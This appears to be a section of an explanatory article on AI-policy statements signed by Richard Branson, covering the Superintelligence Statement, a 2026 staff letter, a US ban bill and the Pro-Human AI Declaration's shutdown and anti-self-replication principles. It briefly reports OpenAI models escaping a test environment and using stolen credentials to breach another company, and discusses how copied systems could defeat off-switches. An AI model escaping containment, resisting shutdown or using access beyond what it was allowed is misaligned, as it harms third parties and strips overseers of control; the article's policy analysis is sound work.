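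This supports Ball's view more than Mowshowitz's. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, already public when the plan appeared, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the plan would prevent companies from training new models even on that scale. People could keep using existing models, and the plan makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but progress in general-purpose AI would stop, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. A more lenient plan might also satisfy the Statement, but it would need a way for regulators to recognise the danger in time.

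Rivals could still cheat, so the plan relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers to uncover secret projects, and on sanctions or stronger measures to stop them. Scher and colleagues concede that governments might one day have to weigh the risk from a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse this surveillance, but they think the present course is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of the technology. The admission that most damages their case is that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign.

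Lord Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the Statement, wrote a personal commentary for the defence think tank RUSI titled *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He proposes that Britain ban the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a global ban, arguing that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. But a government that expects to control superintelligence, or fears that a rival will, has a strong reason to continue. A British ban could set an example, but it would do little to slow companies in California or China.

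### What a famous signature is worth

Neither Branson's signature nor Prince Harry's is evidence that superintelligence is dangerous. A Nobel Prize doesn't necessarily indicate expertise in AI either. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* mentions five Nobel laureates among the signatories, but besides Hinton, those Hardin names include two physicists, an economist and a campaigner against nuclear weapons. The technical case rests on people who know the field, such as Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell, and on the researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta who, according to FLI, also signed.

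Famous people can still serve the Statement's purpose, because it was meant to make opposition visible and they attract attention. They also have as much right as anyone to a view on whether the public should accept the technology. Russell told the podcast that the heads of AI companies feel trapped, since investors would replace any of them who left the race. Branson, who has spent fifty years competing for customers and capital, could also say whether that excuse is believable, but he has not commented on it.

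### What followed in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the number of signatories had passed 1,200 by the next day. Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) connected the letter with a recent scandal over hacking by autonomous AI.

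The staff letter asked for less than the Statement Branson signed. It asked only that developers be able to pause or slow down later, not that they do so yet. The Statement would stop development until those in favor of it had made their case, while the letter would let it continue until somebody decided to slow it. But the letter does address the Statement's weakest point, since no government can enforce a prohibition without tools for checking what developers are doing.

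In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill much closer to the Statement, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason magazine described it in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, which gives regulators something to look for before a superintelligence exists. This makes the ban wider, which Reason objects to in its headline. As a US law, the bill also would not solve the problem of foreign rivals.

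There is no evidence that Branson supported the staff letter or the bill, which has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

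## The March 2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Pro-Human AI Declaration, the third AI text Branson signed, came out on 4 March 2026. It repeats the Statement's demand to prohibit superintelligence as one of 33 principles, alongside others on children's chatbots, personal data and company liability. FLI organised both texts, but this time unions, churches and campaign groups helped with the writing.

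### How the coalition wrote it

Max Tegmark tried out the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan before inviting people to New Orleans for 26 to 28 January. According to Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), about 90 people came, and they learned who the other guests were only when they arrived. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's president, told them that AI companies had turned from building tools to building replacements for people. Richardson recounts in *Keep the Future Human* that Aguirre wanted a declaration by the end of the meeting.

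Each principle won the approval of at least 94 per cent of those present, who included both Trump supporters and people who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president. This agreement is less surprising than their political range suggests, because FLI had picked the guests and most of them already distrusted the AI industry.

NBC News reported in *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* that more than 40 organisations backed the text on publication day. NBC disclosed that its reporter held a fellowship from a centre that has received money from FLI. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has since put the total at 313 organisations and 908 individuals.

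### What the five parts demand

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) states that signatories "agree with the spirit of" its principles, so they need not accept every detail. The preamble, which warns of a "race to replace" people, is attributed only to the Future of Life Institute.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration makes some specific demands. To avoid concentrated power, governments should neither bail out AI corporations nor exempt them from regulation. To protect "the human experience", companies would have to test chatbots before release for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts. Under "human agency and liberty", people could have their personal data deleted even from AI training data, which is hard to do once a model has learned from it. The section on company responsibility includes criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

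The part of the Pro-Human AI Declaration on keeping humans in charge matters most for advanced AI. The declaration would require that operators be able to shut down any powerful system promptly. It would ban designing systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Unless it is obvious that people can control a highly autonomous system, an independent body with the authority to forbid it would have to review it before development starts.

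The rule on design has a gap, because a model can break into other systems without anyone having designed it to. In July 2026, according to Fortune, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter another company's systems. An off-switch may not help either if a system has already copied itself to computers its operators do not control. The independent review is a stronger safeguard because it comes first, but the Declaration does not name a body to carry it out.

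The ban on self-improvement, by contrast, could be too broad. Aguirre told the New Orleans meeting that Anthropic's Claude could already write and improve its own code. If that counts as autonomous self-improvement, the principle forbids work that leading AI companies now do every day.

### A slightly weaker ban on superintelligence

The Declaration's clause on superintelligence resembles the Statement's, but the wording differs. The October Statement, as CyberScoop quotes it, calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" two conditions are met, while the Declaration says development should be prohibited "until" they are met. The Statement's wording lets a government keep the ban after the conditions are met, whereas "until" suggests that the ban ends at that point.

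The scientific condition is also easier to meet. The Declaration requires scientists to agree that the development of superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably", whereas the Statement has "will be done". Doubts about a careless company would therefore no longer prevent the condition from being met. Both texts also require "strong public buy-in" without setting a threshold. The Declaration omits the Statement's definition of superintelligence.

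As worded, the ban Branson signed in March is weaker than the one he signed in October. The drafters probably did not intend to weaken it. They titled the clause "No Superintelligence Race", and the independent review would deal with some of the careless companies that the word "can" lets through.

### What a signer accepts beyond the ban

The Declaration would affect Virgin directly, unlike a ban on superintelligence, which would require nothing of the company because it does not build such systems. Businesses that deploy AI would be legally liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, as developers would. Virgin Voyages, which uses an AI "digital human" to handle customer queries, would be liable for the system's faults and would have to make sure it identified itself as non-human.

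The principles on power and wealth would apply even to perfectly safe AI. A company could build a popular system that anyone can switch off and still violate the principle against monopolies or the one on sharing prosperity broadly.

The Declaration protects children and families in much more detail than workers. Companies may not exploit children through emotional attachment to a chatbot, and AI should not replace family, friends or faith communities. Decisions about AI's role in transforming work need democratic support, but no principle protects jobs, wages or the right to bargain. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is separate from the American union federation whose name it shares, evidently saw this gap. It endorsed the Declaration but added its own statement asking for stronger collective bargaining and a say for workers in how AI is developed and used.

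### Branson's signature and The B Team

The list of signatories, on the same site as the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), includes "Sir Richard Branson, Founder, Virgin Group" thirteenth among the individuals, with no comment. FLI's announcement, Hardin's (2026) *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, does not mention him among the endorsers. NBC News and Nguyen name him but do not quote him.

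Branson probably did not attend the New Orleans meeting. The Future of Life Institute's page for the meeting lists about 100 participants and event staff, and he is not among them. But people could contribute to the declaration without attending, as Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, did by helping to draft it.

Esha Mufti of The B Team is on that page. Branson founded The B Team with Jochen Zeitz, the former head of Puma, to persuade companies to care about people and the planet as well as profit. The group endorsed the Declaration as an organisation, and its chief executive, Leah Seligmann, signed as an individual. So did Jean Oelwang, founding chief executive of Virgin Unite, the Virgin Group's charitable foundation. There is no evidence that any of them brought the text to Branson, though any of them could have. The B Team's endorsement does not count as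 a second statement by Branson.

### The "race to replace" and Branson's three-day weekend

FLI's preamble and Branson's 2018 post conflict on whether machines should take over people's work. The preamble describes replacing people "in most jobs and decision-making roles" as part of the wrong path. Branson expected automation to leave fewer jobs and saw a chance of longer weekends without a loss of pay. He mentioned pilotless planes and did not suggest that anyone should stop building them.

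Branson's plan and the Declaration are closer on money. His plan would pass the gains from automation to workers as pay and free time, and the Declaration calls for the prosperity from AI to be shared broadly. A person could welcome pilotless planes and still object if a few AI companies kept all the proceeds. Only FLI signed the preamble, so Branson could sign the principles without retracting what he wrote in 2018.

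Branson did not sign the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's extra statement, which would be much harder for him to accept. It describes work as "an essential element of human dignity", while he was looking forward to people working less.

### The poll of likely voters

FLI tested the principles through an online poll of 1,004 likely US voters, which Tavern Research conducted on 19 and 20 February 2026. Respondents chose between opposing statements. In the broadest pair, 80 per cent preferred AI that serves people, with humans in charge, children protected and companies accountable, while 10 per cent preferred fast progress with few heavy rules and markets deciding what works. The first option had the support of 89 per cent of Kamala Harris voters and 73 per cent of Trump voters.

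Pairing statements forces people to reject one, which helps because they tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts in front of them. But the stricter statement here combined several popular aims and mentioned no drawbacks, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead in AI, so a respondent who cared only about protecting children would have picked it. The answers show that few voters in either party want fast, lightly regulated AI, but not which rules people would accept or how much they would give up for them.

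Respondents also rated individual principles without being offered an opposing statement. Sixty-nine per cent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until the two conditions are met, and 9 per cent disagreed. Eighty-three per cent wanted operators to be able to shut down powerful systems promptly.

The margin of error is 4.7 percentage points. A simple random sample of 1,004 people would have a margin of about 3.1 points, and one of 435 would have a margin of 4.7. The larger margin probably comes from heavy weighting of the answers. It hardly matters for a lead of 70 points, but it does matter for small differences between principles. Hardin calls human control the most popular principle, at 83 per cent, although FLI's own report gives 85 per cent for people's authority to understand, limit and override AI. Both figures are lower than the one Aguirre had given the New Orleans meeting,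 where he said that 95 per cent of both parties wanted AI regulated.

### Criticisms and the organisers' replies

AInauten's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, a short item in an AI news digest, objects that the Declaration has no concrete means of enforcement. That is correct, since the text provides for no regulator, fine or deadline. Weingarten answered in her interview with Nguyen that people have to force a reluctant government to act and "you start with a statement of principles". She argued that lawmakers could ignore her union on its own but would be nervous if churches and political opponents joined it.

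The organisers have tried to build that pressure. FLI planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements, and the campaign group Ekō is collecting public signatures for policymakers and company executives (Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026)). Aguirre also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, in which more than 50 organisations coordinate policy work. After the November midterm elections, FLI's head of US policy said the movement was winning (Kleinman (2026), in *Statement*). The elections were a poor test of the Declaration because FLI's charitable status bars it from campaigning for candidates.

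Another objection is that general wording holds the coalition together. Steve Bannon and the Progressive Democrats of America can both support the principle that AI must not curtail freedom of speech because they need not agree on what curtails it. Project Liberty Institute, a technology policy group, endorsed the Declaration but said the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". Staff from the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Heritage Foundation attended the meeting, but neither organisation is listed as an endorser.

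Joe Allen, a former technology editor of Bannon's *War Room*, told NBC News that the text came from "painstaking consensus" among people ranging from techno-optimists to "quasi-Luddites". His defence is convincing for the stricter principles, because criminal penalties for executives and a ban on legal personhood for AI are definite positions that a signer could easily have refused, but not for the principle that AI development should create "authentic value", which any company would say it already does.

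FLI deliberately left AI companies out. In 2017 it had gathered more than 100 technologists at Asilomar, California, where they agreed on 23 principles for AI research. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the principles, and all three have since led companies in the AI race that FLI now opposes. Emilia Javorsky, FLI's director of futures, told Nguyen that corporate interests eventually dominate any meeting they attend because of their size and money.

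That is a good reason to write the aims without the industry, and the 2017 principles suggest that company leaders' signatures would not have achieved much anyway. The drawback is that no AI company has promised to install an off-switch or submit to a review. Some people from the industry have signed since, including employees of Google and Meta. The website now features Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later joined Microsoft to lead its AI work, but he did not sign on Microsoft's behalf.

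### No confirmed signature after March 2026

The Declaration is the latest joint statement on AI whose signatory list includes Branson. He could not have signed July's *Pacing the Frontier* because it was a letter from employees of AI companies.

In a letter on 13 October 2026, scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for a global body to write common rules for containing AI models capable of hacking and to log every containment failure. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) connects the letter with the escape of OpenAI's models that summer. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) puts the number of signatories at around 400, while CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026) counts 420 scientists from more than thirty countries. There is no confirmation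 that Branson signed, and a businessman would have been an unusual signatory to a scientists' letter.
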